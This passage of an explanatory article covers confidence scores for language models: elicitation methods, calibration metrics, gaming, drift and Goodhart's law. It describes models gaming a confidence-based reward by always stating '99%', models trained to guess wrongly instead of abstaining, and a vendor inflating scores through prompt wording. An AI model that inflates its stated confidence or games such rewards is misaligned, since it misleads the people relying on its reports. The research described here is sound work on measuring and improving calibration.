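# Confidence scores as stand-ins for correctness: how they are gamed and how they drift in long interactions

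## What a confidence score is and how it is checked

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100, that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. Software that reads invoices attaches one to each figure it extracts, and image classifiers attach one to each label. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give one with almost any answer if the user asks. People want the number because checking the answer itself is slow, expensive or impossible. They then use the score as a proxy, which means they measure it and act on it in place of correctness.

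A firm might use a language model to answer questions about incoming claims. If the model's confidence score for an answer is above 90%, the firm's software acts on the answer without human review. Staff handle the rest. Large vendors suggest a similar arrangement. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, part of the manual for its document-reading service, describes a score of 0.95 as a prediction that is likely correct 19 times out of 20, and suggests using the score to choose between automatic acceptance and human review.

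How much work this saves depends on the scores. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes an inspection system that classifies images of defects in industrial surfaces. With a threshold of 0.90, the system sent 237 of 270 test images (88%) to human review, which would have left staff with most of the work. All 33 images that it accepted were classified correctly, but with so few images, the 95% interval for its accuracy on accepted images reaches down to 89%.

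### What people use the score for

Confidence scores have four common uses: accepting answers, withholding them, passing them on and rewarding the model that gave them. The firm accepts the answers for its high-scoring claims and acts on them before anyone has checked them, and nobody will ever check most of them.

Withholding means replying "I don't know" instead of giving an answer that has a low confidence score. The system can't check the answer against the correct one, because a user who already had the correct answer would probably not be asking. Models often guess instead of withholding. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this to training and evaluation procedures that give more credit for guessing than for admitting uncertainty.

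When a system hands cases on, a low score sends the case to a person or to a larger, more expensive model. A low score can also trigger extra computation on the same question (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, *ConfidenceBench*, 2026). Checking every answer first would require the expensive work on every case, which handing on is meant to avoid. Even so, many cases may need review. In *READY or Not* (2026), a test of AI agents for business use, the share of cases sent to review with Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 0.8% to 22.4% to 37.9% as the accuracy target increased. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 100% at both of the higher targets.

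To reward a model during training, a developer needs a grade for each of its answers, but most questions have no answer key. A confidence score is easy to produce and always available, so the developer can use it in place of a grade.

### How to get a score out of a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that none of these probabilities is the probability that the whole answer is correct. That probability has to be estimated, and there are five common ways to do so.

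The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a figure or phrase, which is called verbal confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to do this on arithmetic questions, using its accuracy on each type of question as the labels. Its stated confidence remained moderately accurate on types of question that were not in the training set. Researchers now mostly use a prompt without such training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt that offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for anything below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for anything above 0.9. Verbal confidence works with any model that produces text, including commercial ones whose inner workings are secret, but the scores are coarse. Alves and Vermeersch collected verbal confidence for 10,705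 answers from a small open model and got only eight distinct values.

Sequence likelihood uses the token probabilities directly. For an answer of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the length-normalised form, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, use, is

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to token $t$ after all the text before it. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The division by $n$ matters, because a plain product shrinks with every token: ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35, whereas the formula gives 0.9.

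Even with that correction, the formula measures the probability of a string of words, which can differ from the probability of the claim. Lin and colleagues noted that if a claim can be worded in many ways, each wording may get a low probability even when the claim itself is certain. Conversely, *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) warns that fluent but wrong text can have a high likelihood, so it uses likelihood as one input to an estimate of success.

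The text before an answer also affects its confidence score. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text before each answer. The average sequence likelihood was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change alone reversed whether sequence likelihood or verbal confidence was judged the better score.

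Self-consistency measures confidence without access to the model's probabilities. The researcher asks the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often it gives the same answer. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 samples as typical; if 15 of them match the answer being scored, the score is 0.75. The method multiplies the computation needed for every question, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score.

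*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 Anthropic study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, introduced a confidence score called P(True). The model answers a question. A new prompt then shows the question with the proposed answer and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability the model puts on option A. When the prompt had no worked examples, the scores bunched around 50% and were poorly calibrated. They became more informative when the prompt also showed several other answers the model had given to the same question.

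A probe bypasses the model's output altogether. While it processes text, a language model computes a long list of numbers at every token, its internal state, and a probe is a small classifier that learns to predict correctness from that list. The one that Alves and Vermeersch built is about as simple as a probe can be:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ holds the 2,304 numbers of the model's final layer at the last token of the answer, rescaled to a common range. $\mathbf{w}$ holds one learned weight for each of them, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. They fitted it on about 75,000 answers that a program had graded against reference answers. The method requires graded answers and access to the model's internals, but probes tend to do better than verbal confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language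 Models* (2026) found this for open models in all three subject areas it covered.

Some scores estimate whether a model will get a question right, rather than whether a particular answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier to make this prediction before the model had answered. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the predicted chance was 18%, but it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the subject came before the question. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, show why the difference between the two kinds of score matters. If a model solves a problem in seven attempts out of ten, the ideal score for the problem is 0.7, but the ideal score for any single attempt is 1 or 0, depending on whether it is correct. Someone deciding how many attempts to run needs the score for the problem, while the claims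 firm needs the score for the attempt because it acts on a single answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right. In the tests reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, so it was overconfident by about 16 points. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model would make the scores badly calibrated but leave their ranking unchanged.

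The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. Zero is perfect.

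The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The Brier score mixes the two qualities. With $p_i$ as the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ as 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

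$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected result.

An example with 100 answers, 60 of them right, shows how much these measures can differ. Score A is 0.60 for every answer. Score B is 0.95 for each right answer and 0.85 for each wrong one.

| | Score A | Score B |
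|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 60 right answers | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Confidence in the 40 wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.29 |

For score A, all the answers fall into one bin with confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.60, so the ECE is zero. Every pair of answers is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.6 × (0.60 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.

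For score B, the right answers fall in one bin, with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 1, and the wrong answers fall in another, with confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.85, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.85² = 0.0015 + 0.289, or about 0.29.

Score A would give the claims firm an accurate overall error rate, but the firm couldn't use it to separate right answers from wrong ones, because any threshold would accept either all the answers or none. With score B and a threshold of 0.90, the firm accepts the 60 right answers and reviews the 40 wrong ones. This is the ideal result, but it depends on a lucky choice of threshold. If the firm had chosen 0.80, expecting at least 80% of the accepted answers to be right, it would have accepted all 100, including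 the 40 wrong ones.

Score B is more useful because it is easy to repair. Recalibration, which adjusts scores after the fact to match observed accuracy, would turn 0.95 into 1 and 0.85 into 0, making B perfect on all three measures. It can't help score A, which holds no information about which answers are wrong. Yet A does better on both the ECE and the Brier score. The ECE also depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. With five bins instead of ten, all of B's answers fall in the same bin and its ECE drops from 0.37 to 0.31, even though the scores are unchanged.

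Real models come close to both patterns. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then attempt them. Its stated probabilities averaged 0.617, but it settled 9 of the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, a rate of 0.103. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that comes from stating 50% every time. The ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these probabilities to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many the model would settle.

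The closest match to score A is the stated confidence of DeepSeek V4 in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how models judge a writer's age. It stayed around 88 out of 100 in every case and gave almost no indication of whether a particular answer was correct. Three other models in the study did worse, reporting higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right.

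Alves and Vermeersch found both patterns in one experiment. Verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.07, which looks respectable, but an AUROC of 0.57, which is close to guessing. Their probe had a much worse ECE of 0.22 but an AUROC of 0.88. Recalibration then cut the probe's ECE to 0.006 without changing its ranking. When they required 95% accuracy among accepted answers, they could accept 62% of all answers using the probe and none using verbal confidence. The experiment used one small model and almost entirely one set of reading-comprehension questions, so the exact figures will not carry over to larger systems. But in any system, rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot improve the ranking.

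A model can appear better calibrated than another just because it is more accurate. If two models attach a confidence of 1.0 to every answer, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, their ECEs are 0.40 and 0.10, even though both assign confidence in the same way. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of case to argue that raw ECE and Brier scores partly measure accuracy. It also reports that the better-calibrated model of a pair often changed once accuracy was held equal. The same problem affects ConfidenceBench, which ranked 15 models by the Brier score of their verbal confidence. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105, and the worst scored 0.367. Some of that spread comes from differences in how many questions each model got right.

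None of the five methods is best in every case. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured calibration on models' first answers to trivia questions. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, sequence likelihood had an ECE of 6%, compared with 20% to 23% for self-consistency, verbal confidence and P(True). With Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, self-consistency had the lowest ECE of these four methods at 15%, compared with 24% for sequence likelihood and 44% for verbal confidence. A probe that the researchers trained for the purpose did better than all four on both models, at 5% and 8%. On harder material, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared self-consistency, verbal confidence and P(True) and concluded that none was reliable enough to use alone for deciding when a model should withhold an answer. It used only 50 questions per test, too few to rank the three methods.

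### Gaming and drift

These measures describe a score at the time of the test. A score that passes can become unreliable later, in two ways that call for different remedies.

Gaming a confidence score means changing it for gain without improving what it is supposed to measure. For example, a vendor whose fee depends on how many claims go through automatically could reword the prompt so that the model states higher confidence scores without giving better answers.

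A training process can game a confidence score without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a grading procedure gives the answer a number (the reward), and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. This strengthens whatever raised the reward, whether or not the developer wanted it. If the reward is the confidence the model states in its own answer, the model can get a high reward by writing "99%" after every answer, even when the answers are wrong.

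Drift is a change in the relation between a score and what it should measure that happens over time, or over the turns of a conversation, without anyone trying to cause it. The claims firm would face drift if next year's claims differed from those it used to choose its threshold. Alves and Vermeersch simulated such a change by applying their probe to six sets of questions that were not in its training data. At the same threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. Keeping accuracy at 95% required a stricter threshold, and the share of answers the probe could accept fell from 62% to 21%. Part of the cause was that the model itself answered 65% of the new questions correctly, down from 81%.

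Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people regularly review a sample of high-confidence answers to address drift, and that the firm recalibrate when the numbers change. This is sensible, but it does little against gaming, because whoever gains from a high score can also raise the recalibrated one. Preventing gaming requires changing who gains from a high score or stopping those people from influencing it.

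Researchers disagree about how far a confidence score can replace a check. One view is that a well-calibrated score can stand in for correctness, because a decision-maker who knows the true chance of error can weigh the risk without inspecting each answer. Another is that a score becomes unreliable once someone benefits from changing it, however well calibrated it was before. A third is that confidence measures how consistently a model arrives at an answer, and that a model can be consistently wrong.

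## The view that a well-calibrated score can stand in for correctness

People who hold this view accept that a confidence score differs from correctness, but they argue that a decision-maker can act sensibly without knowing whether each answer is right, just as a farmer can plan around a weather forecast. Forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are well calibrated if, over many such forecasts, it rains about 70% of the time, even though some of those days stay dry. Confidence scores have to meet the same standard, and they also have to tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Developers can measure both qualities on a sample of graded answers and train models to improve them.

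Human reviewers also make mistakes. If the claims firm knows that about 26 of every 1,000 accepted answers will be wrong, it can set money aside for the errors and compare the rate with that of its own staff, even without knowing which answers are wrong.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest reporting

This argument needs scores that report the true chance of being right, and the Brier score gives developers a way to train for them. Suppose that an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, given everything the model has to go on, and that the model reports a confidence of $c$. The Brier loss is $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

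$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p - 2pc + c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The report has no effect on the first term, $p(1-p)$. The second term is zero when $c = p$ and positive for any other report, so reporting the true chance gives the lowest expected loss. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. With $p = 0.7$, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21, a report of 0.9 has 0.25 and a report of 1 has 0.30.

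Similar-looking rules lack this property. If the loss were the unsquared gap between confidence and outcome, the expected loss would be $p(1-c) + (1-p)c$. With $p = 0.7$, the expected loss would be 0.42 for the honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1. A model trained on that rule would learn to report a confidence of 1 whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination because the formula has a term for each. The second term measures miscalibration. The first is small when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, which happens when the model has good evidence about which of its answers are right.

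### Acting on a threshold

With calibrated scores, the claims firm can calculate which answers to accept. Suppose a human review costs 10 dollars and an undetected wrong answer costs 125 dollars. Accepting an answer with confidence $c$ has an expected cost of $125(1-c)$ dollars, which is less than the cost of a review when $c$ is above 0.92. The firm should therefore accept those answers and review the rest.

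The table below applies this to 1,000 answers with perfectly calibrated scores: 300 at 0.99, 200 at 0.95, 200 at 0.90, 200 at 0.70 and 100 at 0.50. The total cost assumes that reviewers catch every error.

| Lowest score accepted | Answers accepted | Wrong answers among them | Error rate among accepted answers | Total cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 143 | 14.3% | 17,875 |
| 0.70 | 900 | 93 | 10.3% | 12,625 |
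| 0.90 | 700 | 33 | 4.7% | 7,125 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 13 | 2.6% | 6,625 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 7,375 |

As the firm accepts fewer answers, the error rate among them falls and the cost of review rises. The cheapest policy is to accept answers scored 0.95 and above, which matches the earlier calculation. A calibrated score can stand in for correctness in the sense that the firm could fill in the whole table before checking any of these answers, because the expected number of errors is the sum of $1-c$ over the accepted ones.

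The error rate in each row is an average, and answers that barely pass the threshold are wrong more often than that. With a threshold of 0.90, 4.7% of all accepted answers are wrong, but the error rate is 10% for those that only just pass.

The savings also depend on how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If all 1,000 answers had the same calibrated score of 0.857, the firm's only choices would be to accept them all, at a cost of 17,875 dollars, or review them all for 10,000. Reliable scores are harder to obtain for AI agents, whose confidence at the final step of a long task may not reflect earlier mistakes.

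### Getting calibrated scores

Early evidence was encouraging. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the options appeared in a suitable format. But later stages of training can undo this calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

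The easiest remedy is recalibration. A developer grades held-out answers, which played no part in building the model or its scores, and groups them by score. The software then replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its group. If 150 of 200 answers with a score of 0.90 are right, future answers with that score get 0.75 instead. With 200 answers, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. With enough graded answers, the method works very well on similar questions, as it did for Alves and Vermeersch's probe.

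Damani and colleagues tried to train a model to state calibrated scores in the first place. The usual reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance earns as little as a mistake. They had the model state a confidence $q$ after each answer, and subtracted the Brier loss from the usual reward:

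$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the derivation above gives an expected reward of

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is again highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, compared with 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance. The correctness term is needed because a reward for calibration alone can favour wrong answers given with zero confidence.

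The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed one of the two relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. For comparison, they trained a second copy with the usual reward, then trained a separate classifier on graded answers to score that copy's output.

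| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, scores from the classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

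With the usual reward, the model's stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Its ECE of 0.37 at 63.0% accuracy is what a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. ECE on HotpotQA still fell from 0.53 to 0.37 during this training, but only because the model answered more questions correctly. Adding the Brier term lowered ECE to 0.03 and reduced accuracy by about one point.

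Calibration was weaker on the unfamiliar sets. The ECE of 0.21 was the best of any method tested, but confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 points on average. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that this error is often high in absolute terms. But the scores ranked answers almost as well as they did on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.69. That is useful in practice because recalibration cannot repair poor ranking.

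Adding a classifier sometimes worked as well as training the model, or better. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems, both methods had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, but the classifier ranked answers better (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.67). A version of the model that was first trained on 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty ranked answers as well as the classifier, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions was 43.8%, about seven percentage points lower than without those examples.

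The researchers also used the scores in place of grades. They had the model trained on HotpotQA answer each question several times, then weighted each answer by its stated confidence to choose among them. This was more accurate than a simple majority vote. The scores were still clearly flawed on unfamiliar questions, where the model's confidence in answers that could not all be true often added up to more than 100%.

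### Why models still overclaim

Developers may be able to train models to state calibrated confidence, but they also need a reason to do so. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that the tests used to compare models instead give developers a reason to train models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't. Only one of the ten influential tests they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers choose their data, training methods and models partly by these results, so models keep guessing.

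Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered slightly more questions correctly, 21.8% compared with 20.2%. Its lower score in the ordinary test therefore reflected how often it declined.

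The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The test-maker picks a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$. For a model whose chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Answering earns a positive score on average only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should decline. Penalising errors is an old idea, and Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. They propose also telling the model the penalty, so that it can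 adjust.

Four models answered SimpleQA questions under a stated penalty for wrong answers: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still had negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment also tested whether the new scoring would give developers a reason to reduce errors. Each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. In the ordinary test, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but also its right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the same procedure raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

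Kalai and colleagues do not think a calibrated score is enough. A model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, yet all its answers would be false. Some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so withholding the answer may be better in many applications. Their own remedy is also limited in practice, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering.

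The abstention penalty and the reward that Damani and colleagues used are closely related. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that combining the penalty across all thresholds gives a reward under which honest confidence is the best policy. Imagine that a model states its confidence $c$ once, and that its answer then counts in every test whose threshold is below $c$. If the test with threshold $t$ has a weight of $2(1-t)$, the totals are

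$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

for a right and a wrong answer. These are exactly the rewards in Damani and colleagues' experiment. Training on the Brier term thus prepares a model for every threshold at once, and the user can choose one later.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, and all but three of the models tested at the time were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The firm also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

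The rates differ widely between models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions at its maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis' October article on Gemini 4 Carbon gives rates of 11% for that model, 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives Artificial Analysis' spring 2026 figures for models from the same three developers.

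| Developer | Spring 2026 | October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 86% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 50% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11%; Gemini 4 Argon: 4% |

The models ran at different effort settings, and the November article refers to version 1.1 of the test, so small changes over time mean little. Knowledge can improve while guessing decreases. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that when OpenAI made this replacement in September, accuracy rose by 8 points and the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%.

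A model can have both a high rate and high accuracy. GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy of any model in the spring, at 57%. Its rate was 86%, so out of 100 questions it answered 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly, and declined about 6. With Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would have scored 57 − 111 = −54. A low rate doesn't prove quality, because a model can achieve it by declining almost everything. On a leaderboard from autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%. The highest accuracy there was 67%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

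These figures show whether a model answers when it doesn't know, but not what confidence score it would attach to the answer. A model that guesses often might still give its guesses low scores, so the claims firm's threshold would catch them. Another model might rarely guess but give every answer 95%, right or wrong, so the firm could not use its scores to find the remaining errors.

### What the view has to assume

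The case for acting on a calibrated score depends on having labels from the conditions in which people will use it. Staff at the claims firm review the low-scoring answers, so the firm collects plenty of labels for those and almost none for the answers it accepts. To find out whether the accepted answers are as accurate as their scores imply, it has to check a large random sample of them. With an expected error rate of 2.6%, a check of 50 accepted answers would find one or two errors, but it could easily find the same number if the true rate were twice as high. A check of 500 would find about 13 errors at the expected rate and 26 at double that rate.

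When nobody can grade the answers, a developer can only calibrate the score on other questions and hope that the calibration carries over. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, even though those questions were still short and had known answers.

The view also assumes that nobody has a reason to distort the score. Under the Brier score, honest reporting is the best strategy only for someone who gains nothing else from the report, and the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny because it grows with the square of the difference between the reported and true probabilities. Suppose the firm charges its software vendor 1 dollar per unit of Brier loss. Reporting 0.93 for an answer with a true chance of 0.88 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected loss, or a quarter of a cent. It also lifts the answer over the firm's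 threshold of 0.92, so the claim goes through automatically. If the vendor earns even one cent for each such claim, it profits from exaggerating.

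## The view that a score fails once someone gains by moving it

The vendor in this example exaggerates because its income depends on the score. Critics of confidence scores consider this normal. They argue that a calibration test measures a score before anyone has a reason to move it. Once an institution pays people or trains models according to the score, someone gains from moving it, and its link to correctness weakens.

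### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The argument began in economics. In the 1970s, central banks set targets for money supply growth because past data showed a stable relationship between money and the rest of the economy. The relationship then broke down. Goodhart (1984) wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management*, first presented in 1975, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), he recalled that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

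The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

These laws cover several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The table applies each to the claims firm.

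| Variant | What breaks the link between score and goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects errors in the score | The firm accepts the top-scoring answers, including those that the score overrates |
| Extremal | Selection leads to unusual cases where the old relationship does not hold | The highest scores go to a type of claim that was absent from the calibration data |
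| Causal | The user of the score changes the conditions that made it accurate | The firm stops reviewing high-scoring claims, so nobody corrects the customer records that the model relies on |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals changes the score | The vendor rewords the prompt so that the model states higher confidence |

### Choosing high scores and changing them

A score can mislead even if nobody tampers with it. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question, each with a 70% chance of being right. Each answer's score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low, so the scores are right on average. But if the firm's software picks the answer with the highest score, it will pick one scored at 0.80 in about 999 cases out of 1,000, and that answer still has only a 70% chance of being right. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects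 this regressional effect to the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the effect to choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests it is the easiest variant to correct. Recalibration is enough here, because it would lower the score of 0.80 to 0.70. Choosing the answer with the highest recalibrated score then does no harm, as long as the other answers' scores give no further information about whether the chosen one is correct.

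Rare but large errors are more dangerous, because they barely change the average. Suppose that 99% of a model's answers have a score of 0.70 and are right 70% of the time, while the other 1% are fluent falsehoods with a score of 0.99. The ECE is only 0.01. If the model writes one answer per question, about 69% of its answers are right. If it writes 100 and the software picks the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a fluent falsehood and gets picked, so accuracy falls to 26%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the general problem. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a large amount.

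Recalibrating a score helps little when someone is acting to change it. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* describes how the authorities in French colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The authorities could not have fixed this by estimating how many dead rats each tail represented, because the catchers could always supply more tails.

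### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) shows how easy it is to pass a calibration test. The table gives the ECE and Brier score of four ways to forecast the weather in an imaginary place where it rains every second day.

| Forecast | Chance of rain stated on dry days | On rainy days | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
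| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 10% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
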